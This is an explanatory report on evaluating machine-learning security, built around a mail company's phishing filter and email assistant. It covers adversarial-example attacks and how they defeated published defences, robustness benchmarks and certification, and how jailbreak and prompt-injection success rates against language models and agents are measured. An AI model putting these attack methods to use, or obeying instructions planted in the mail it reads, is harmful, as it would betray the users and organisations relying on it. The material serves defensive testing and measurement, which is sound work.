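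The developers base the detailed requirements on these weaknesses and the organisation's risk appetite. In the NCSC's example, a chat assistant that accepts any input may be open to prompt injection, which could expose private data. The NCSC recommends restricting or filtering the input and limiting the sensitive data the model can access. For the mail company, limiting the data might mean giving the assistant access to one employee's inbox at a time.

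Developers then update the threat model with what they have learned. The NCSC advises them to think like an attacker at regular intervals and whenever they make an important design decision, and to consider automated tests against known attacks. The NCSC also recommends evaluating the security requirements and holding a formal security review before the model goes into production.

A model that learns from its users still needs testing after release. The NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new one, which may need tests as rigorous as those before the original release. The mail filter learns from staff reports in every round of training, so the company needs a test that is practical to repeat each time.

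The principles contain no rule for turning risk appetite into a number, and the NCSC says they are neither a checklist nor a complete framework for grading a system. *Security and Privacy* describes a common way to set priorities, in which developers score each threat for likelihood and damage and multiply the scores. The company might use the results to decide to deal with a hijacked assistant before leaked training data, but it can't use them to decide whether a 5% success rate is acceptable, because the scores are only relative.

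### How strong an attacker to assume

Many published attacks use gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's loss. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate these gradients and use them to search for an input that the model gets wrong. People disagree about whether a requirement should assume such an attacker.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly guess. They searched a database of more than 1,600 reported AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also studied a commercial detector of phishing websites, which had marked 9,174 inputs as uncertain in July 2022. They looked through 4,600 of these and found 100 pages that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, and altered or omitted company names.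 These tricks don't require computing a gradient, and some are decades old.

This is good evidence that simple methods work, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would have excluded any page that an attacker had refined until the detector confidently scored it as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot tell for certain how an attacker made a page. In the slides for their 2023 conference talk, they write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in response to whether real attackers compute gradients.

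Their economic argument, which doesn't depend on that sample, is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works and defenders have limited money, so a threat model should include the costs on both sides. They found 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave an attack's cost in dollars, none measured human effort, and 20% experimented on real machine-learning systems.

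Gilmer and colleagues also want realistic attackers, but their complaint is that more than fifty papers on defences had assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product where an attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. People who stream a boxing match illegally, for instance, can crop the picture or add a border to escape copyright detection, because their viewers don't mind. These attackers have more freedom than the usual research setting allows, so making a test more realistic does not always make it weaker.

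The main reason to assume a strong attacker is that a defence has to withstand attacks that nobody has developed yet, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues. That study examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and defeated seven. Some defences had only made gradients useless to the standard attacks, and new techniques got around this. Keeping the filter secret is similarly fragile, since the company could lose a copy in an ordinary data breach.

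Testing against a strong attacker, one who can compute gradients, can also be a convenient substitute for testing against a patient one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients by arguing that they could try random changes, keep the best and repeat, which is much the same search without the gradient to guide it. A test with gradients may then find the same weaknesses sooner. This argument rests on an assumption about how attackers would behave, not on observations of them.

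Recent work has not settled the dispute. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers gradient attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions, because outsiders cannot see the model's gradients and the features they would have to change are tightly linked. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of real cases, so it adds little independent evidence. Raff and colleagues consider attacks with full knowledge of a model to be impractical against the average company, because anyone with that much access probably has easier ways to do damage. In experiments they cite, evasion succeeded 100% of the time with full knowledge but at most 33% of the time with imperfect knowledge. They make exceptions for companies that have already lost data and for models installed on customers' machines. In one of their cases, someone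 reverse-engineered an antivirus product's list of trusted files and used text from it to disguise malware.

Real cases are the best guide to what attackers want and what they can change, but the company can be more pessimistic about what attackers know, because a leak or a new tool can suddenly give them more information. It can sensibly test against both an ordinary phisher and one who has a copy of the filter, with a stricter limit for the ordinary phisher. Failing the second test would show how much the company depends on keeping the filter secret, though it would not prove that an attack is likely. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

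### Four requirements for the mail system

The table applies the template to the mail system. All its numbers are invented, and the company would still have to justify the thresholds.

| Failure | Attacker | Event | Measure | Threshold still to be justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaded filter | Outside sender who knows the filter's design; 100 messages and one week's work | A password-stealing message reaches an inbox | Share of test campaigns with at least one delivery | At most 5% of campaigns; at most 1% of ordinary mail quarantined |
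| Hijacked assistant | Outside sender who knows the assistant's defences; 50 attempts per goal | The assistant sends mail or reveals information against the employee's wishes | Share of attack goals reached within 50 attempts | At most 1% of goals; at least 95% of ordinary tasks completed |
| Leaked mail | Employee with normal access to the assistant; 10,000 queries | The employee recovers confidential text from a colleague's mail used in fine-tuning | Share of sampled confidential messages recovered | At most 0.1% of messages; summary quality falls by at most 2% |
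| Poisoned training data | Someone with five staff accounts; 200 false reports per training round | The retrained filter passes a chosen phishing message or blocks a chosen supplier | Share of trial retrainings in which the attacker's goal is reached | At most 5% of retrainings; accuracy on ordinary mail falls by at most 0.2 points |

Two of these failures can expose the same salary letter. A hijacked assistant might read the letter in an inbox and send it to a stranger, or a curious colleague might get the model to repeat it after the model memorised it in fine-tuning. Blocking outgoing mail would help only with the hijacked assistant, so a single requirement that "the assistant must not leak mail" would be hard to test, and failures to meet it would be hard to fix.

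Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as unrealistic for the average company, but the report button makes it much easier here. *Security and Privacy* suggests accepting a label only when several users agree or an expert confirms it. If the company required agreement from six accounts, the attacker in the table, who has five, would need to steal one more. The company would then need to find out how hard that is.

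The assistant's supplier could plant a backdoor before delivery without using the report button, so the poisoning requirement does not cover this attack. The company needs a separate requirement and a different test for it.

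## Measuring and training resistance to manipulated inputs

For the evasion requirement, the company has to say which altered messages count and how it will search for them. Researchers developed most methods for this on images, where a change is a list of numbers and a limit on it is easy to define.

### Allowed changes and robust accuracy

A tester has to fix Δ, the set of allowed changes, because an attacker with no limit could replace a cat with a dog, and a classifier that then answered "dog" would be right. For images, Δ is usually a cap on the change to each pixel value, which is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the cap is normally 8/255, so the attacker may change each of a photograph's 3,072 values by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Some tests instead limit the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This lets an attacker change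 a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples (x, y) for which

h(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because the model must be correct under every allowed change to an image. Ordinary accuracy takes one run of the model per image, but a complete check of one CIFAR-10 image could take 17 to the power of 3,072 runs, because each of its 3,072 values has up to 17 possible settings. Testers instead run an attack, which searches for an allowed change that causes an error, and count the images on which the search fails. The search can miss errors that exist, so the measured value is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A stronger attack can lower this value but not raise it, as long as the tester keeps the errors that earlier attacks found.

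Random changes to inputs are a very poor way to search for rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. They also advise testers to combine attacks image by image, counting the model as fooled on an image if any attack succeeds. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40% of the images, with no overlap. Accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on 80% of the images, so the accuracy to report is 20%.

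### How the search works

The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random allowed change. It then repeats one update:

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(gradient of the loss), −ε, ε)

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, moving every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a value has moved more than ε from its original, "clip" brings it back to that limit. With a step of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a pixel can reach the limit in four updates, and the remaining updates let the search change direction.

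Measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used to test it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a model trained with one method had 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD but 42.43% under a stronger combination of attacks. Testing with PGD alone would have overstated its robustness by nearly nine percentage points.

### How weak tests misled the field

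For several years, researchers published defences that looked strong because they had not been tested hard enough. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) traces this pattern back to ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, all of which failed against attacks designed for them.

The 2018 study that defeated seven of nine new defences, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, explained why the tests had failed. The defences interfered with the gradient that PGD follows, and they did so in three ways:

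- **Shattered gradients:** the defence includes a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter that cleans up the image. The attacker runs the filter as normal but ignores it when calculating the gradient. This works because the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original.
- **Random gradients:** the defence alters each input at random, so a gradient from one run misleads on the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
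- **Vanishing or exploding gradients:** the defence passes the input through a long loop, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker rewrites the problem to search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged.

Six of the seven defences failed completely and one failed in part. Four of them, used alone, had 0% accuracy under the new attacks. The study also lists signs of a broken test. If a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, or an attacker who cannot see the model does better than one who can, the stronger attack isn't working properly. Any classifier should also fall to 0% accuracy when the attacker can change the image without limit, so a defence that stays above 0% in that test has only disrupted the attack's search.

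Carlini and colleagues built these symptoms into a checklist, which includes confirming that doubling the number of attack steps finds no more errors and trying attacks that don't use gradients. Testers should also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and hard to work out from the model's answers. Fresh random noise on each input meets these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the outputs does not, because an attacker can subtract the expected output and recover it. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item.

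Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that developers tested almost no new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But the researchers got past all 13 of the recent defences they tried, which came from three leading conferences, using only well-known techniques.

One of these defences randomly masks parts of images and then reconstructs them. Its developers had attacked it by ignoring the reconstruction when they calculated gradients, which left accuracy at 35%. Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the gradient over 40 random masks, and accuracy fell to 15%. For a version that included adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50% to 32%. Adversarial training alone gives the same network more than 40%, so adding the masking and reconstruction had made the model weaker.

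A second defence gave each class its own detector, which rejected images that did not seem to belong to that class. Its developers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the scores of *all* the wrong detectors, but an attack needs to fool only the detector for the class the model has been tricked into choosing. Tramèr and colleagues, who had initially expected the defence to withstand attack, targeted one class at a time and cut robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

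The developers of a third defence tested it with a non-standard version of PGD that left out the "sign" operation. Their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function but over 32% with another. The two rates usually differ by a few points, so Tramèr and colleagues looked at the code and found the omission. The developers told them the omission was intentional.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. It does show that a report of testing with adaptive attacks is, by itself, weak evidence that a defence works. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each has to fit the particular defence.

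### AutoAttack and RobustBench

But building an attack by hand for every new model is slow and makes results hard to compare. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard where every model is tested with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that set their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a random search that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The organisers also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and a separate column lists the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each model.

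In April 2026, RobustBench listed these results among others for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, 2024 (first place) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse (second place) | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
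| Stable Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |

The best score has therefore risen by about 30 points since 2018, but an attacker can still fool the leading model on more than a quarter of the images. Scores are lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top model on RobustBench's list has a robust accuracy of 42.66%.

The last three rows show why AutoAttack cannot replace adaptive tests. MeanSparse adds a step to an already trained network, and it would lead the table if models were ranked by AutoAttack alone. A PGD attack adapted to that step lowered its score by about two points, which moved it out of first place. Stable Neural ODE lost seven points to an attack that included input changes found on a different model. k-Winners-Take-All is one of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated. It keeps only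 the largest signals in each layer in order to scramble the gradient. Running two of AutoAttack's own components some more times more than halved its score.

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than the leaderboard's best, and 95.76% ordinary accuracy. The result may well hold up, but MeanSparse's 75.28% did not, and RobustBench had not listed the new model by April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the same 2024 model first. To save computation, it used a quarter of the test images and a reduced set of attacks, which put its scores about half a point above the leaderboard's.

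### Proofs by randomised smoothing

An attack can only give an upper bound on a model's robustness, so a lower bound requires a proof. Proving one directly for even a modest neural network often takes too much computation. Randomised smoothing instead proves a bound for the majority vote of the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

The defender makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and asks the network to classify them all. The noise on every pixel value comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The system then returns the class that the network chose most often. Let p₁ be the probability that the network chooses this class for a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. No change to the input with an ℓ2 norm below R can alter the result of the vote, where

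R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ is 0.5 (with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1), p₁ is 0.99 and p₂ is 0.01, then R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The formula works because an attacker who changes the input only moves the centre of a cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the network receives mostly the same images as before. A move of length r can lower Φ⁻¹(p₁) and raise Φ⁻¹(p₂) by at most r/σ each, so the two classes cannot tie until r reaches R. The argument does not depend on the network or the attacker's method, so it also covers attacks not yet invented.

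In practice, the defender has to estimate p₁ from a sample and use a cautious value. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 93.3%. The runner-up can then have at most 6.7%, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is about 1.9. A large certified radius therefore requires running the network many times on each input. More noise would also increase the radius, but only if the network could still recognise the images.

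The certificate shows only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer may be wrong. It covers only changes measured by ℓ2 distance. The standard leaderboard attack on CIFAR-10 can shift each of an image's 3,072 values by up to 8/255, for an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74. A radius of 1.16 doesn't cover that attack, though it would if the limit were 5/255. The certificate also doesn't cover rotated images.

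Carlini and colleagues point out that proofs of this kind concern specific examples, so a team that certifies its test images has proved nothing about new ones. Smoothing can certify each new input, but if an attacker manipulated that input before it arrived, the certificate covers small changes to the manipulated image rather than the original. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes Shadow Attack, a method designed to break certified defences. Such an attack can succeed without contradicting the proof if its change is larger than the certified radius.

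Proofs and attacks are most informative together. RobustBench includes one small network, verified by a different method, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%. The true value lies between them, so only about 40 of the 10,000 test images remain in doubt. But the network's ordinary accuracy is only 44.73%. A buyer could choose this network, whose robust accuracy is low but known almost exactly, or the leading model, whose measured robust accuracy of 73.71% may fall under a future attack.

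### Adversarial training and TRADES

Nearly all the models near the top of the leaderboard use adversarial training. It replaces the ordinary training loss with the adversarial risk defined earlier, averaged over the training examples:

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(h(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, which determine h. Training alternates between the maximum and the minimum:

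1. Take a batch of training images and attack the current model with PGD, usually for ten steps, to find a harmful change for each image.
2. Calculate the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
3. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated model.

Adversarial training generates new altered images as the model changes, so the model cannot succeed by memorizing a fixed set. But PGD may not find the worst change to an image, so training lowers an underestimate of the true adversarial risk.

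If the search for attacks during training is too weak, the model can learn to resist only that search. Some developers use a single-step search to save time. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, two such methods with a limit of 12/255 produced models that got 80% and 62% of ordinary images right but 0% of attacked ones, a collapse that ordinary accuracy did not reveal. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half its runs. With a safeguard added, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The only method that did better in that comparison uses several attack steps and needs several times as much computation.

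TRADES, a popular variation, separates accuracy from stability:

ℓ(h(x), y) + β × max over δ in Δ of D(h(x), h(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, D measures how far the model's class probabilities move when the attacker alters the image, whether or not the original answer was right. A higher weight β generally lowers ordinary accuracy and raises robust accuracy.

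The compromise is not always so neat. Wu and colleagues trained one network with five values of β:

| | β = 2 | β = 3 | β = 4 | β = 5 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 95.21% | 94.35% | 94.07% | 93.39% | 93.07% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 71.22% | 71.31% | 71.06% | 70.98% | 70.69% |

Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered ordinary accuracy by two points and did not improve robustness. The differences in robust accuracy are small enough to be noise, but a developer would have little reason to choose a value above 3 for this network. Earlier work on a different architecture found that 5 worked best, so developers have to tune β for each model.

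### What robustness costs

The leading model's accuracy on ordinary images is only 1.1 points below that of the undefended model on the same leaderboard. This gap understates the accuracy lost by making a model robust, because the two networks have different designs and the robust one trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with undefended models of the same or a similar design. The robust models were less accurate on ordinary images by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. About half the matches were approximate. With exact matches only, the gap on CIFAR-100 shrinks to 14.0 points, and the others hardly change.

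A company can enter such gaps into Raff and colleagues' break-even calculation after correcting for how often robust models fail under attack. The CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel examined withstood AutoAttack on an average of only 53% of images, a far higher failure rate than the formula assumes. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is an attack that would always fool an undefended model. For every 10,000 inputs, the average robust model makes about 760 additional ordinary mistakes and prevents about 0.53 successful attacks. It is worth using only if a successful attack costs at least 1,400 times as much as an ordinary mistake.

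Adversarial training also requires a lot of computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the model in first place. Their paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, puts each round of ten-step adversarial training at nine times the computation of an ordinary round. Training their best model to sort tiny photographs into ten classes took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

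Much of the recent progress has come from additional data. When Wu and colleagues trained a network only on CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 77.2% on ordinary images and 56.9% under a 40-step attack. When 90% of the training images came from an image generator, those figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. More data improved both, so part of the apparent trade-off between accuracy and robustness is due to a shortage of examples.

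Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much data and computation anyone used. They estimated that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The exact figure is unreliable because it extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude, but the results still give strong reason to think that scale alone won't solve the problem.

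A small study by Bartoldson and colleagues gives a reason for the ceiling. They showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would also level off near 90%. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Yang and colleagues had earlier found that photographs of different classes in CIFAR-10 are much further apart than the attack can reach, but they compared only existing photographs with one another. An altered horse can stop looking like a horse without coming close to any existing photograph of a deer. A robust accuracy of 100% would then be the wrong target, because the model would have to give answers that people consider mistaken.

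### What a limit on pixel changes misses

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits are a poor match for real threats, but defend them as a useful exercise because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. Resisting tiny changes does not show that a model will resist that attacker. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) states that evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness to every other type.

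This applies even to a switch from one norm to another. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that training on ℓ∞ attacks gives only limited protection under other measures of distance. *Auto-ART* (2026) runs attacks under three norms to expose failures that testing under one would miss, and Carlini and colleagues suggest also testing any defence that claims to be general against rotations, shifts and common image faults. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that small changes to a network's first layers and its training scheme improved robustness to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, and improved it even more against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks not used in training. These attacks still make only small numerical changes to pixels, however. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no existing defence combines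 scalability, guarantees and practical robustness well enough for deployed systems that handle images and text.

Robust accuracy also doesn't measure the attacker's effort, since an error that took 10,000 steps to find counts the same as one that took five. Papernot observes that early research on evasion considered this effort but most later work did not, probably because anyone can alter an image file instantly. Attacks on a system that detects network intrusions may take much more effort, because the attacker has to keep adapting as the defenders change what they measure. He suggests that a system could withhold low-confidence answers. An attacker could learn to stay above the confidence threshold, but would have to work harder. A test that reported only robust accuracy against unlimited effort might show no benefit from this.

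For some tasks, the tester can drop the distance limit and imitate Gilmer and colleagues' content-constrained attacker, who may change anything except the payload. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise want image attacks to produce only pictures that still fit their labels.

To test its filter, the mail company could have a person or a program reword a phishing message, keep the versions to which the filter gives the lowest scores, and repeat. People would then check that the final version could still get an employee to hand over a password, since otherwise it isn't a successful attack. The company could add the successful messages to the filter's training data, which would be a rough form of adversarial training. It should then test with different rewriters, because Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to the attack used in training. The share of messages that the filter stops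 in these tests will only be an upper bound on its resistance, because a more inventive phisher could get more messages through.

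## Measuring attack success against language models and agents

The mail filter sorts messages into two classes, so a tester can compare its answers with labels. The assistant writes text and sends mail, which leaves no such labels to compare against, and an attacker can put almost anything into a message it will read. Testers therefore choose goals an attacker might have, such as getting the assistant to forward an invoice to a stranger. They make one or more attempts at each and report the share of goals that a judge counts as reached. The judge may be a person, a short program or another language model.

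The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. Developers use it to show that a new model is safer than the last one, and buyers use it to choose between suppliers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that these comparisons often don't support the conclusions people draw from them.

### What the rate estimates

People use the attack success rate from one test to predict how often untried attacks will succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with using survival rates in a drug trial to estimate survival among future patients. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three, we can't conclude that the new drug is better, because the two rates cover different periods.

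The quantity behind the rate is the chance that an attacker reaches a goal, and a tester has to fix four things to define it. The success criterion, s, decides which responses to which requests count as successes. The goal distribution, D, describes which goals matter and how often each comes up. The conditions cover what the attacker knows and may do, along with the settings of the model. Finally, an aggregation rule turns several attempts at one goal into a single yes or no. If one success in K attempts is enough, the quantity is

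α(K) = probability that s = 1 for at least one of K responses, for a goal drawn from D

A test replaces D with a list of n goals, and s with a judge that makes mistakes:

attack success rate = (number of goals with at least one response that the judge accepts) / n

The name is a little misleading, since the rate usually counts goals rather than attacks.

A measured attack success rate can be meaningless if the test requests are poorly chosen. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods using 160 supposedly harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, might break it in seven, and clearly would not in two. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5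 and GPT-4 and treated this as a failure to enforce the policy, but many of these successes may have been answers to permissible questions.

### One attempt or 392

Huang and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for the established one. For their own method, they collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 model settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the request counted as a success if the judge accepted it. For the established method, they collected one response per request.

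The aggregation rule alone could produce a gap of this size. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent responses succeeds is about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that 0.89 and 0.31 estimate different quantities. They suggest giving the established method 392 tries as well, but do not claim that it is better.

They also reran part of the experiment on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, using one setting at a time. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% under nearly every setting, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose as the settings made the model's choice of words more random. As the earlier example of fifty harmful requests showed, repeated attempts help more when many requests have some chance of success than when a few account for nearly all the successes. Extra randomness made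 many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had had almost none, and some of these then succeeded over repeated attempts.

Repeating the same request is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat. The success rate was 0.83 with 50 tries at a highly random setting, compared with the 0.31 that Chu and colleagues had reported for one try. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods had scored 0.88 on this model with about 50 tries, and most of the others had scored below 0.6. These comparisons are approximate because the judges differed. Even so, researchers who propose a new attack should first show that it succeeds more often than 50 tries of the unaltered request.

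The conditions of a test can change which model looks safest. *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models with single prompts and with conversations in which the attacker reacted to refusals. The attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversation. For Anthropic's Claude models, it rose from low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate for single prompts but the lowest of all in conversation, about 8%, so a buyer who looked only at single prompts would have passed over it. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved its rate from 88%. Cisco's interest in alarming results, as a seller of security products, would not explain why the ranking changed.

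FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, counts reusable attacks instead of goals. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test in which the group ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models. It was looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost of finding one with this search method is above $14,200. Apruzzese and colleagues complained that hardly any research gave an attack's cost in dollars, and here the cost is easier to interpret than the rate. However, FAR.AI used only publicly documented techniques, and an attacker with a new one might pay much less.

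### When the judge is wrong

Even with the right goals and a fair number of attempts, the judge makes mistakes. Take one response per goal, and let α be the share of responses that really are successes. The judge flags a share TPR of these (its true positive rate), which contributes TPR × α to the measured rate. The remaining 1 − α are failures, and the judge wrongly flags a share FPR of them (its false positive rate). The measured rate is therefore, on average,

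TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that each fail half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured attack success rate is 0.60 for the first and 0.46 for the second. A true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on the first system, and 76% and 16% on the second, would fit these results. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't show that it overcounts successful attacks on the first system and undercounts them on the second, so a buyer would see a 14-point difference in safety between two equally vulnerable systems.

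If the tester knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 both give 0.5. To find the error rates, people have to check a sample of the judge's decisions for each system and each attack method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely do this, and they cite several reasons to expect the error rates to differ between systems and attacks. Two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of responding safely for a harmful answer, but seldom made this mistake with other models. Some attacks make a model produce nonsense, which judges may mistake for compliance. Huang and colleagues' judge flagged responses that contained no words, until they filtered those out.

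False positives matter most when attacks rarely succeed. If the mail company's assistant never did anything wrong, a judge with an FPR of 2% would still report an attack success rate of 2%, over the company's limit of 1%. With 50 attempts per goal, even a judge with an FPR of 1% would wrongly report a success on about 40% of goals, assuming its errors are independent. A person can check every reported success, because a good system produces few of them, but should also check a sample of the reported failures for successes the judge missed.

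The company can avoid some of this by choosing goals that need no judgement. For example, it could put a unique reference number in a confidential test message and search all outgoing mail for it. The search would miss a reply that paraphrased the message without the number, so some goals will still need a judge.

### The Resilience Gap

The "Resilience Gap" is a model's safety score without an attack minus its score on the same kinds of request under attack. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, introduced it in *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, with a draft benchmark covering 39 text models. Their scores fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points under a standard set of jailbreaks, and 35 received a lower safety grade. Five models that also accept images lost an average of 25.27 points.

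The same judge scores both halves of the test, which removes one source of error. If its error rates are the same in both halves, the formula above gives

measured gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

The false positives cancel, but the judge's errors still shrink the measured gap. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% would measure a real fall of 20 points as 12. The false positives also don't fully cancel if attacks change the style of the responses in ways that affect the judge, as the nonsense answers do.

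The gap between a model's scores with and without attacks shows how much of its good behaviour depends on users behaving well. It should be reported with both scores, because a small gap doesn't mean that a model is safe. A model whose score falls from 60 to 55 under attack has a smaller gap than one that falls from 98 to 88, but that is no reason to prefer it. Using standard attacks makes models comparable, but these attacks aren't tailored to each model, as an adaptive attacker's would be.

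### What to count when a model can act

An agent can do harm by sending mail, changing files or spending money, so testers have more things they could count. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of security in systems where several language-model agents work together, examined 44 evaluations. Thirteen calculated an attack success rate, but they counted different units and events. The review therefore recommends putting "per-agent", "per-message" or "per-run" in front of the rate.

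Suppose the mail company has five agents that pass invoices to one another. A tester runs the system ten times, with 20 messages per run. In six of the runs, one agent obeys one planted instruction. The attack success rate is 60% per run, 12% per agent and 3% per message. All three rates are correct, but someone selling the system would probably quote the 3% because it is the lowest.

For the company, the number of users matters too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and attack every agent that summarises it. If the attack has a 0.2% chance of success at each inbox, it will hijack two of the thousand assistants on average. The hijacks may cluster, because assistants with the same model and settings can fail together.

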